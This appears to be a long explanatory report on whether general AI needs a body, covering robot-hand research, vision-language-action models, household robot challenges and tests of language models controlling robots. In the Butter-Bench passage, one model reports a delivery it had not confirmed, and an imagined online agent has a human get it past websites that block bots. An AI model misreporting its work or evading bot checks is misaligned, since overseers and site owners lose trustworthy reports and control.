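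Ma and Narayanan's premise about cause and effect is weaker. They hold that an agent must act and observe the results, and that software environments allow this, since an agent can change a line of code and watch the program crash. But people also learn about causes they have never interfered with, such as those that move the planets. A model can likewise read the results of other people's experiments, so acting may be less necessary than they suppose. That would strengthen their case that a body is unnecessary but weaken their case for grounding. An agent that understands why programs crash also may not understand why glasses break.

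As evidence of learning from experience, they cite systems that taught themselves to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. These systems show that trial and error can work without a body, at least in games with fixed rules. Models that can discuss almost anything have been much worse at learning as they go. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Each of the four properties therefore exists in some system without a body, but it is less clear that any one system has all four to a human degree.

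Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing. A human helper transfers funds and gets it past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. The argument is about whether thinking requires a body, and the agent doesn't need the helper to think, though critics could say that the helper serves as its body.

In two sentences, they say that physical intuition may require a body but that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Anyone who thinks a general mind must be able to predict whether a stack of plates will fall can reject their definition, and they admit that different definitions could lead to different conclusions. They also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a simulated world rich enough to replace the real one would be hard to build. That concession looks too generous given what language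 models could already do in January 2026.

Part of the dispute is about the word "embodied", which covers very different systems depending on who uses it.

| Who | Does a simulated humanoid count as embodied? | Does a software agent that acts online and learns from the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | No | No |
| Ma and Narayanan | No | No |
| Fellous and colleagues | Yes | Probably not |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Yes | Probably not |
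| Paolo and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

If a network achieved general intelligence after ten years in a simulated house, Ma and Narayanan would count it as a success for grounding without a body, while Fellous and colleagues would count it as a success for embodiment.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a 2023 lecture, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. It could presumably do logic and mathematics, but he accepts that its thoughts would be limited, since it is hard to see how it could have the concept of what red looks like. He also says that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, though he doesn't claim that they do. He doesn't address how much harder it would be to build a pure thinker than one with eyes.

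### What models without bodies have achieved

In November 2026 mathematicians got a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many of them had considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. Brooks wrote in 1990 that reasoning becomes simple once an agent can move and react. But an AI that has never moved has now helped to solve a problem that the best human reasoners had failed to solve for more than 150 years, so the ability to move and react can't be a precondition for the most advanced abstract reasoning.

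Mathematics is also the subject in which a body should matter least. It would suit Chalmers's pure thinker, and a computer can check a proof without observing the physical world. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn how wet glass behaves. How well current models design devices and direct robots is better evidence.

Some versions of the developmental claim are now false. A system does not need a body to hold a conversation, work out how colours relate to one another, or do original mathematics. The full claim is still open, because no system yet has the breadth that the claim rules out. The best model still fails at more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and a defender can say that progress will stall before models can do them all. But a stall would support the claim only if models kept failing at spatial work, such as bathroom layouts and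 3D modelling, while mastering everything else. That pattern would suggest that something about space can't be learned from a screen. If models failed equally at long projects of every kind, the likelier cause would be memory or planning.

A weaker version of the claim looks much safer. It is quite possible that no mind could become general without experience of the physical world from some source, but that experience can evidently be second-hand. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, who found out that stoves burn and that ice is slippery. Video records how people walk, pour and carry. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that laboratory workers had spent decades measuring.

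Second-hand experience leaves out what people never needed to write down. Recipes don't mention how hard to hold an egg, because every reader already knows, and a video of someone cracking one shows the movement of the fingers but not the force. A model that has to control a hand needs measurements of that force, and someone has to collect them using a human or robotic hand.

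## Robot learning from OpenAI's robot hand to general robot models

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI tried to make up for the shortage of physical experience with simulation. Its researchers trained neural networks to control a simulated robot hand, which could practise handling a cube as often as necessary, and then used the same networks to control a real hand. In October 2019 the real hand solved a Rubik's Cube. A year later OpenAI stopped working on robots because it expected faster progress elsewhere, including in language models. Robotics companies now use models trained on text and images as the starting point for robots that can do many different tasks. This order of events is evidence about whether general intelligence requires robots or leads to them.

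### Training a hand in a simulator

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries movements, gets a reward when they bring it closer to a goal, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded movements. This takes far more practice than a real robot hand could withstand, but thousands of simulated hands can practise at once.

Simulators get the physics slightly wrong. The friction between a fingertip and a plastic cube is very hard to measure, and a network trained with the wrong friction may drop the real cube. OpenAI dealt with this through domain randomisation, changing the friction, sizes, weights and other properties from one simulated attempt to the next. A network that succeeds across these variations will probably work on the real robot too, as long as the real properties fall within the simulated ranges. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) showed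 that a network trained this way could turn a block to requested positions in a real five-fingered hand.

The appearance of simulated camera pictures also needs to be varied. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the researchers trained another network to estimate from pictures which way the cube was facing. When they trained it on simulated pictures without this variation, its error was about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on the real cube, which is no better than guessing. With varied pictures, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

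The researchers still had to decide how much to vary each property, and the right amount changed with the equipment. The network from 2018 had typically managed 13 turns of the block in a row, but it managed only two when they ran it again on their 2019 set-up. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a summary for general readers, explains how they automated the choice. Training began in a single simulated world. Whenever the network did well enough, the program widened the range of some property, such as the size of the cube, and the network had to learn again. By the end, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the heaviest cubes weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

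The table shows the average number of times each network turned the block before dropping it, running out of time or reaching the maximum of 50.

| How the researchers set the ranges | Turns in simulation | Turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With the same training time, the network with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one with automatically set ranges, but about five times worse on the real hand. A robot's score on a simulated benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform on real hardware.

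The networks also had a memory, which let them adapt to the physics of each environment. In simulated trials, the first turn of the cube took longest, and the time per turn then fell by about 1.6 seconds to around 4 seconds. The researchers could work out the size of the cube from the network's internal state with more than 80 per cent accuracy, although they had not trained the network to record it. This adaptability probably explains why the real hand kept working, though less well, when they put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a plush giraffe.

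### How often the hand solved the cube

Kociemba's algorithm, a standard program for solving the cube, chose which faces to turn, and the network only had to turn them. OpenAI had a simulated hand solving the cube by July 2017, two months after the project began. The real hand took another 27 months. Almost all the work went into a physical skill that children acquire in a few years, much as one would expect from Moravec's paradox.

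The researchers tested the hand by giving it a solved cube and having it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. The sequence consisted of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the cube, or 43 steps in all. The best network completed the sequence in two of ten trials, and at least half of it in six. OpenAI announced these results as success rates of 20 and 60 per cent. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

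Both results also relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the network had only cameras, it got halfway in two of ten trials and never finished.

A success rate of 20 per cent sounds worse than the hand's control of individual movements really was. If every step was equally likely to fail, then:

p⁴³ = 0.2, so p ≈ 0.963

The hand therefore got about 96 per cent of the steps right, though it was more likely to fail early on, while the network was still adapting. To finish the sequence 99 per cent of the time, it would have to get 99.98 per cent of the steps right. Housework also consists of long sequences, so a robot that seems competent at each part of a job can still be useless at the whole job.

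Researchers still use the method. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), for example, trains robot hands with between 22 and 28 motorised joints in a simulator that varies the hand's stiffness from 0.8 to 1.25 times its original value. But the method has not produced a hand that can do whatever it is told. OpenAI's network learned only how to turn a cube.

### Why OpenAI left robotics and came back

Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work, said in an interview for Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?* that he had disbanded the robotics team, mainly for lack of data. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that its robots generated themselves. By then he thought that pretraining, such as teaching a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, could give a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no comparable store of data.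 He still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company would probably have continued with it, but OpenAI's goal was AGI, and robots looked like a slow way to get there.

The company had made the decision in October 2020, according to its statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. It said other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, led to faster progress. This method rewards a model for answers people prefer, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

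Zaremba also said that if he were running a robotics company, he would find a market with fairly simple movements, hire many people to help record a million examples, and train a model to imitate them. He thought his colleagues were too excited about reinforcement learning and underrated imitation. He expected models that understood video to help too, but they needed far more computing power than text models and would have been hard to run fast enough to control a robot. Much of this turned out to be right.

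OpenAI rebuilt a robotics team in 2024, according to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). It also formed a partnership with the humanoid maker Figure. The partnership ended in February 2025, the same month OpenAI opened a laboratory in San Francisco. By January 2026, about 100 people were collecting data there, some of them teaching a robotic arm to do household tasks, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026).

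If 100 people at such a laboratory each recorded six hours of data a day for 250 days a year, they would produce 150,000 hours a year. That is more than nine times the waking hours of LeCun's four-year-old, but tiny compared with the text used to train language models, which developers did not have to pay anyone to write.

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a group called OpenAI Robotics. It would first build robots to help skilled workers construct infrastructure, and eventually a personal robot for everyone (Qin, 2026, *OpenAI官宣进军机器人赛道，短期内专注研发协助型机器人*). By 19 September the company was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May. The jobs included a gear designer, a supply-chain manager and data-collection staff (Huxiu, 2026, *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略*). OpenAI's advertisement for an *Operations Program Manager* describes the team's aim as general-purpose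 robotics and "AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world environments".

Two months later OpenAI dissolved the separate team again. Its robotics researchers joined the main research group, and its hardware staff moved to the division that develops products. The company told Shao that it had expected video models such as Sora to be the best basis for robots at the start of the year, but that its general models had since proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the change to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs after a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its reasons for the reorganisation may not have been purely scientific. The company still plans to show a humanoid in 2027.

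### How a vision-language-action model works

Most attempts at a general robot now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", and outputs robot movements.

The network begins as an ordinary model trained on pictures and text from the internet. Before it controls a robot, it has learned from this data what mugs and sinks look like, and that mugs go in sinks.

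Next, people record demonstrations, usually by teleoperation. An operator steers the robot's arms through the task while a computer stores what the cameras see and how the arms move. Engineers then use many demonstrations, with different mugs and kitchens, to fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on new data. It now learns to predict the operator's next movement instead of the next word.

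Google researchers built the first such model, RT-2, in 2023. They fine-tuned an existing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could output a gripper's position and rotation as a sequence of numbers (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 wrote these numbers much as it wrote words. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and needed four AI chips outside the robot, and it could issue only one to three commands a second, which is slower than a person reacts when catching a slipping mug.

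Later models compensate for the delay by predicting a short sequence of movements at a time. The company Physical Intelligence added a smaller network for movement to its first model, π0, released in 2024. On the company's faster robots, π0 plans 50 positions, enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out the first half-second of the plan, then the model uses new camera images to plan again. The motion is smooth, but the robot may be slow to detect an unexpected change in the middle of a sequence.

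Robots that only imitate also have trouble recovering from mistakes. If every demonstrator picked up the mug by its handle and the robot knocks the handle out of reach, no demonstration covers its new situation. Its next movement is likely to be worse, which takes it even further from what it has seen. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of the fragility of current robots to this growing error. A long-standing remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have an expert show it what to do next.

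Robots also improve with practice, which has brought reinforcement learning back into use. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a version of its model that learned from its own attempts as well as from people's corrections. A second network estimated how well an attempt was going at each moment. The robot's model then learned which movements had helped and which had hurt, so that engineers could instruct it to use the helpful kind. The company reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists the same stages of pretraining, imitation and practice, and adds one in which robots keep learning after delivery.

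Some companies divide the work among several networks. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, one model reasons about the task and plans the steps, and another turns each step into movement. According to Singh (2026), in *What Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Means for the Future of Autonomous Machines*, these robots can adapt to new situations because they combine reasoning with motor control. Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, describes the three layers of Figure's Helix 02. The top layer reasons, the middle one turns what the robot sees into actions such as grasping, and the lowest keeps it balanced. The lowest layer has only 10 million parameters and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which suggests that balance needs very little of what a language model knows.

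### What the pictures and text contribute

RT-2 is also the clearest early evidence that pretraining on the internet helps robots. Google had already trained another model, RT-1, on the same kind of robot demonstrations. In unfamiliar situations, RT-1 succeeded 32 per cent of the time and RT-2 62 per cent. RT-2 was a much larger network, which could account for some of the difference. But when the researchers trained a large version from scratch, without the internet pictures and text, it did very badly, so increasing the size did not help on its own.

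Physical Intelligence took this further with π0.5, which it tested in homes that the model had never seen. Only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other sources, including internet images and robots fixed to tables. The model got better at tidying unfamiliar rooms as the number of homes in its training data rose. After about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test home itself. That is encouraging because it is feasible to collect demonstrations in a hundred homes, but not in every home.

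Companies rarely publish robots' success rates for whole jobs in unfamiliar homes. At a discussion in Beijing, reported in TMTPost's *物理AI的落地拷问*, Zhang Quanlu of the computing company Infinigence said that success rates fall considerably when the background, the type of object or its position changes. He did not think robots had reached the minimum standard for real workplaces.

### Holson's household challenges

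In autumn 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of tests that are harder to dismiss as tricks. He chose everyday tasks in five categories (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work) and graded them bronze, silver or gold by difficulty. The gold tasks included getting through a self-closing door with a lever handle, using a key, peeling an orange, washing a greasy pan, and hanging up a dress shirt that starts partly inside out.

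Robots completed several of these tasks within months. In December, Physical Intelligence reported that versions of its π0.6 model, fine-tuned for each task, had got through the door, used the key and washed the pan. In laundry, the model completed only the silver task, turning a sock the right way out, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. It also completed the silver task in fingertip work, opening a thin plastic dog-waste bag.

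These were real achievements, and by Christmas they had disproved any claim made in September that such tasks were decades away. But the robots completed the tasks only about half the time on average, which is too unreliable for everyday household tasks such as unlocking the front door. The company had also collected demonstrations of each task in advance, so the results are better evidence of how quickly a robot can learn a known task than of general ability. The Metaculus question about the model car has the same weakness.

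Physical Intelligence repeated the fine-tuning with a network that had learned from pictures and text but not from earlier robot data, and that network failed almost completely at the tasks. Knowledge from the internet helps a robot learn, but it evidently doesn't replace experience of moving things.

The shirt sleeve is a different sort of failure, because no amount of training makes a gripper narrower.

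### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Allen, thinks today's methods leave out the most important kind of data, which is touch. He traces the difficulty of getting robots to handle objects back to Heinrich Ernst's work in 1961. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which respond to pressure, vibration, stretching and slipping. The videos of people at work that companies use to train humanoids record none of this, and neither do most teleoperated demonstrations. Brooks argues that deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and represent them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he thinks robots that learn from video are learning from the wrong data.

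He supports this with an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, who filmed someone taking a match from a box and lighting it. This took about seven seconds with normal fingertips. After an injection numbed them, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took roughly four times as long.

But the person with numb fingers did light the match. People who use a split hook, a prosthesis with two metal fingers that open and close by a cable, also cook, dress and do skilled manual work without any feeling at the hook's tips. They sense some force through the pull of the cable and the pressure of the socket, but far less than a hand's 17,000 receptors provide. Some were born without the hand, so they never had its fingertips to learn from. Good eyesight and control can therefore make up for much of what touch provides.

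Teleoperation gives another reason to doubt that touch is indispensable. When an operator folds a shirt through a robot that can't feel anything, this shows that the cameras supply enough information for a person to do the task. But robots trained this way learn only tasks that people can do without touch, which excludes tasks like finding a key at the bottom of a bag.

On the definitional claim, the examples of the hook and the numb fingers are fairly strong evidence that a machine could do a wide range of physical work without a human sense of touch. They are weaker evidence that it could do the work economically, because a worker who takes four times as long over every small object costs four times as much per object, which would matter in industries that handle small parts. Brooks is probably right that robots will need something like touch to match people's speed, but if he means that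 they can't become dexterous without it, he is probably wrong.

The general models of 2026 seem to fit this pattern. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well at coarse tasks but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and force.

Adding touch is partly a manufacturing problem. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use. Some robot hands have up to 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, but none combines that flexibility with human strength, sensitivity and reliability. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). The magazine concluded that hands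 built to match the human form tend to be fragile, expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations.

### How to watch a demonstration

Most people, including most AI researchers, can judge robots only from videos. Newman points out that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, that the scene may be arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and that editing can hide slowness and mistakes. He suggests asking which difficulties the scene leaves out. His examples include handling soft or floppy things, finding an object in a cluttered room, changing the plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen, and knowing enough about the household to do the job as its owner would want.

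OpenAI's robot hand is instructive because OpenAI published its failures along with the video. The video showed a complete, unedited solution, but viewers could not tell from it that the hand usually failed at the hardest scramble or that another program had chosen the moves. The demonstration also avoided nearly everything on Newman's list, since the hand sat in a cage and handled only one object.

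The sprinting humanoids avoid fewer difficulties than they seem to. Tiangong Ultra ran its 100-metre sprint in public at a set time, so nobody could pick the best of many attempts. Asséo noted that the robot couldn't stop after the sprint and crashed into a padded barrier, which a promotional video might well have left out.

Long unbroken runs are much better evidence than a single success. If a robot fails a fraction f of the time, its chance of completing n tasks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives a convenient rule:

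f ≈ 3 / n

If a robot completes 30 tasks without a failure, one can be fairly confident that it fails less than 10 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. A video of a robot handling one dishwasher rules out almost no failure rate, and even 300 successes in one kitchen are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in another.

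Brooks (2025) makes the same complaint in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, a talk subtitled "Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient". But he also calls this a golden age for putting robots to work, because smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, and electric scooters have done the same for motors and batteries. His doubts are about humanoids with human dexterity, and much useful physical work requires neither a humanoid body nor human dexterity.

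### Humanoids at work

Ordinary industrial robots are already widespread. China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, which Asséo gives as 59 per cent of the world total, implying about 600,000 worldwide. The research firm Omdia put worldwide humanoid shipments that year at about 13,000, or roughly one for every 46 new industrial robots. Many of those humanoids went to laboratories, schools, shows or centres that collect training data.

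A few humanoid robots have done factory work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours of running time, or around 72 parts an hour, at a single task in a fixed place. The forearm, which holds much of the machinery for the hand, failed most often. The price BMW paid is not public, so it's hard to tell whether the work was economically meaningful or mainly an experiment for both companies.

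Companies that might employ robots in large numbers remain unconvinced. In the Beijing discussion reported by TMTPost, Tang Kai of the delivery company SF Express said that his warehouses were ready but the machines wore out too quickly, and that no supplier had a robot that could work round the clock in one place for long periods. Liu Dong, who runs a robotics company, said the industry had produced many demonstrations but still couldn't do the work. Sun Li of the electronics maker TCL said that even after a system succeeds in one factory, much of the engineering has to be redone for the next, because the conveyor vibrates differently, the equipment needs recalibrating and the old computers are incompatible. Liu expected robots to need another five to ten years to handle complex settings.

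*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives a scale of robot autonomy. At level 0, a person controls every movement. At level 3, a robot follows spoken or written instructions through several steps, but someone has to be available to help. At level 4, it completes long jobs without anyone on site, and at level 5 it can work anywhere. The survey places vision-language-action models at level 3 and finds no evidence of sustained, unattended level 4 work across a broad domain. It exaggerates in describing these models as working blind once they have started, since they receive new visual input after every short sequence of movements. Its finding on unattended work still agrees with Tang and Liu.

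Asséo and his co-author, both investors, expect robots to do assembly-line handling within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo has a reason to be optimistic because he helps sell AGIBOT's humanoids in Europe, yet he still expects general help at home to come last. If AGI had to include general housework, their estimate would put it no earlier than 2036 to 2041, however capable language models were by then.

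### Which came first

General AI systems have helped robotics far more than robotics has helped them. This suggests that robots are not a prerequisite for general intelligence, since otherwise work on robots should have contributed to the most general systems. OpenAI dropped its robot hand, trained language models instead, and returned to robotics when those models could help. RT-2 improved on RT-1 by using knowledge from the internet. No leading language model is known to have gained its ability in mathematics, law or programming from anything a robot learned.

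This is good evidence that AI could get this far without robots, but not that it can go the rest of the way without them. Researchers began with text because there was so much of it, as Zaremba's reasons for closing his team show. Had the internet contained trillions of recordings of hands at work and hardly any writing, they might have built dexterous robots first and taught them to talk later. The order in which AI gained these abilities reflects which data was easy to get as much as which ability depends on the other.

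General AI also accounts for only part of the progress in robotics so far. Pretraining helped robots interpret instructions and identify objects, but Physical Intelligence still needed robot data to get its robot through a door, and Figure still needed a more durable forearm. Although a language model can learn from fewer demonstrations, engineers still have to test a new forearm in physical trials.

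The developmental claim would gain support if training on robot data made a general model better at a task unrelated to robots, such as planning a research project or following a legal argument. This experiment has become practical because laboratories now record robots for thousands of hours a week, and OpenAI's robotics researchers work alongside the people who train its general models.

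## Language models given control of robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, expects general AI to do far more for robots than AI has so far. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he claims that an AI system able to do every remote job "can also operate a robot". If he is right, the imagined system that breaks the glasses would soon learn to load a dishwasher without breaking them, much as it had learned to audit accounts.

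### What "every remote job" includes

Binder argues that remote work is harder than it looks. To do all of it, from mechanical engineering to animation, a system would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. With those skills, it could run machinery as soon as someone gave it actuators. He adds that people have long done physical work by remote control. They have used manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery this way. In his view, the machines were good enough decades ago but lacked a cheap and competent controller.

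Pilots fly drones through a computer, and surgeons can steer a surgical robot from another city. If these count as remote jobs, an AI that does every remote job can operate robots by definition, but this doesn't show whether other skills lead to that ability.

If they don't count, the claim is substantive but has less support, because ordinary desk work involves very little real-time control. An animator has to know how a dropped cup falls, but can take all afternoon to animate it. Dingel and Neiman's count of remote jobs leaves out driving and running machines, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work delivered as finished files. An AI could do all the work in both without ever having controlled anything in real time.

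The comparison with human operators is also weaker evidence than it seems. An accountant could probably operate an excavator passably within days, but she learned to judge distance and force through practice since infancy, not through accountancy.

Binder's best premise is that an AGI can learn on the job. A system that can learn any unfamiliar desk job from instructions, practice and correction may be able to learn to operate a robot the same way. Researchers can test this by giving general models control of a robot. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI, so their failures don't refute the argument, but the tests can show whether skill with robots rises with general ability.

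### Passing the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) made the physical part as easy as they could. At the company Andon Labs, they gave language models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The model chose simple commands, such as driving forward, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message. It had to deliver butter to someone elsewhere in the building. Three people who did not know the layout drove the same robot through a web page.

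| Task | Best model's success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the entrance | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

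Across all six tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best-scoring model with 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 and GPT-5 with 30, while people averaged 95. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then returned to its charger six seconds later. Claude rotated too far while trying to get a better view of a bag, and stopped after writing "I'm lost!" Sharrock and colleagues attribute even the 60 per cent score for route planning mostly to luck, because the models kept aiming straight through walls and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident.

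Each model tried each task only five times, so their ranking means little. The gap between models and people, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Controlling this robot from a web page is a remote job that needs no dexterity, and in 2025, models that could already write good software were bad at it.

### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six after the organisers gave it a hint about connecting to the robot. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. One contest between two small teams is weak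 evidence of how much Claude helped.

Before the contest, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot dog. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved each step. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes to complete the four tasks that both human teams finished, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds.

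It still couldn't fetch the ball, because after moving the dog into position behind it, it knocked the ball about with too little control to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed this with some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more experience of robots also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog was capable of the task.

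Opus 4.7 had become fast at the parts of the project that are ordinary software work, such as working out how to connect to a sensor. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics, and that the gains came from general scaling. Binder would predict this for the software work, but fetching the ball depended on reacting to something that kept moving.

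### Why delay matters

A robot has to sense, decide, move and sense again, and the time this takes limits what it can do. If a mug slides off a table 75 centimetres high, it reaches the floor in

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.75 / 9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put the rate needed to control a legged robot in real time at about 83 decisions a second. The language models they tested made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is at least 200 times too slow.

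Newer models can be slower still, because they think for longer. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, at an average of 40 seconds each. The calls took about 2 hours 46 minutes in total, and the walk was possible only because the simulator paused the physics during each one. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a four-legged robot kept going for five seconds when GPT-6 Astra steered it directly at 50 commands a second.

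Engineers therefore usually split the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. Williams traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Its language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, beginning with finding a rag, and other software moved the robot. The planner can take several seconds to make a decision if the controller keeps the robot upright meanwhile. The controller may be a vision-language-action model or a much simpler program that only handles balance.

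Berman and colleagues found that a model's success depended as much on how it controlled the robot as on which model it was. When models moved a simulated arm directly, the best completed 5.5 per cent of a set of kitchen tasks, and many completed none. They did far better when supervising a vision-language-action model that could already do the tasks, but worse than that model did alone, because they often overrode good moves. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model always failed alone, the strongest supervising models completed some attempts.

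*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several ways of dividing the work on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. The controller is Physical Intelligence's π0.5, given extra training on the benchmark.

| Who controls the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets goals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra checks π0.5's moves, four at a time | 25.8% |
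| Astra alone, with notes it made from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra checks π0.5's moves and has the notes | 54.2% |

Having the planner give the controller goals achieved nothing here. The planner helped by checking the controller's moves and correcting them before they were made, so fully separating planning from movement may be the wrong design. The best combination also used about seven times as much model input and output as checking moves without the notes.

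### The models of autumn 2026

On 17 August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* described progress in robotics as "only weakly coupled" to progress in frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 17 days later. Astra can choose the exact positions for a robot's gripper itself, and Williams reports that it briefly led the RoboDojo rankings, ahead of models built for robots. It had also improved at remote work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a computer-use test, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. Its demonstrations included 3D models of a house and a car's transmission. These skills arrived together, which gives some support to Binder's premise about spatial reasoning.

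*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also describes tests on eight real robots, for which Astra had no demonstrations or special training. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place a rigid object. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

In one successful task, Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the hand holding the flower blocked its own camera's view of the opening. The robot had two arms, so Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see the vase, then put the flower in. Teleoperated demonstrations rarely include this step because a human operator can look at the vase directly. Astra apparently worked out what it needed to see, which is how Binder expects general reasoning to carry over to robot control.

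A model that recognises an object may still grip it badly. In a simulated contest reported in Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. It lifted the pot with both hands after being told to use the handles. The general models in that contest beat a specialised one at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring.

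Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) comes closest to testing learning on the job. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid and had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. It then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

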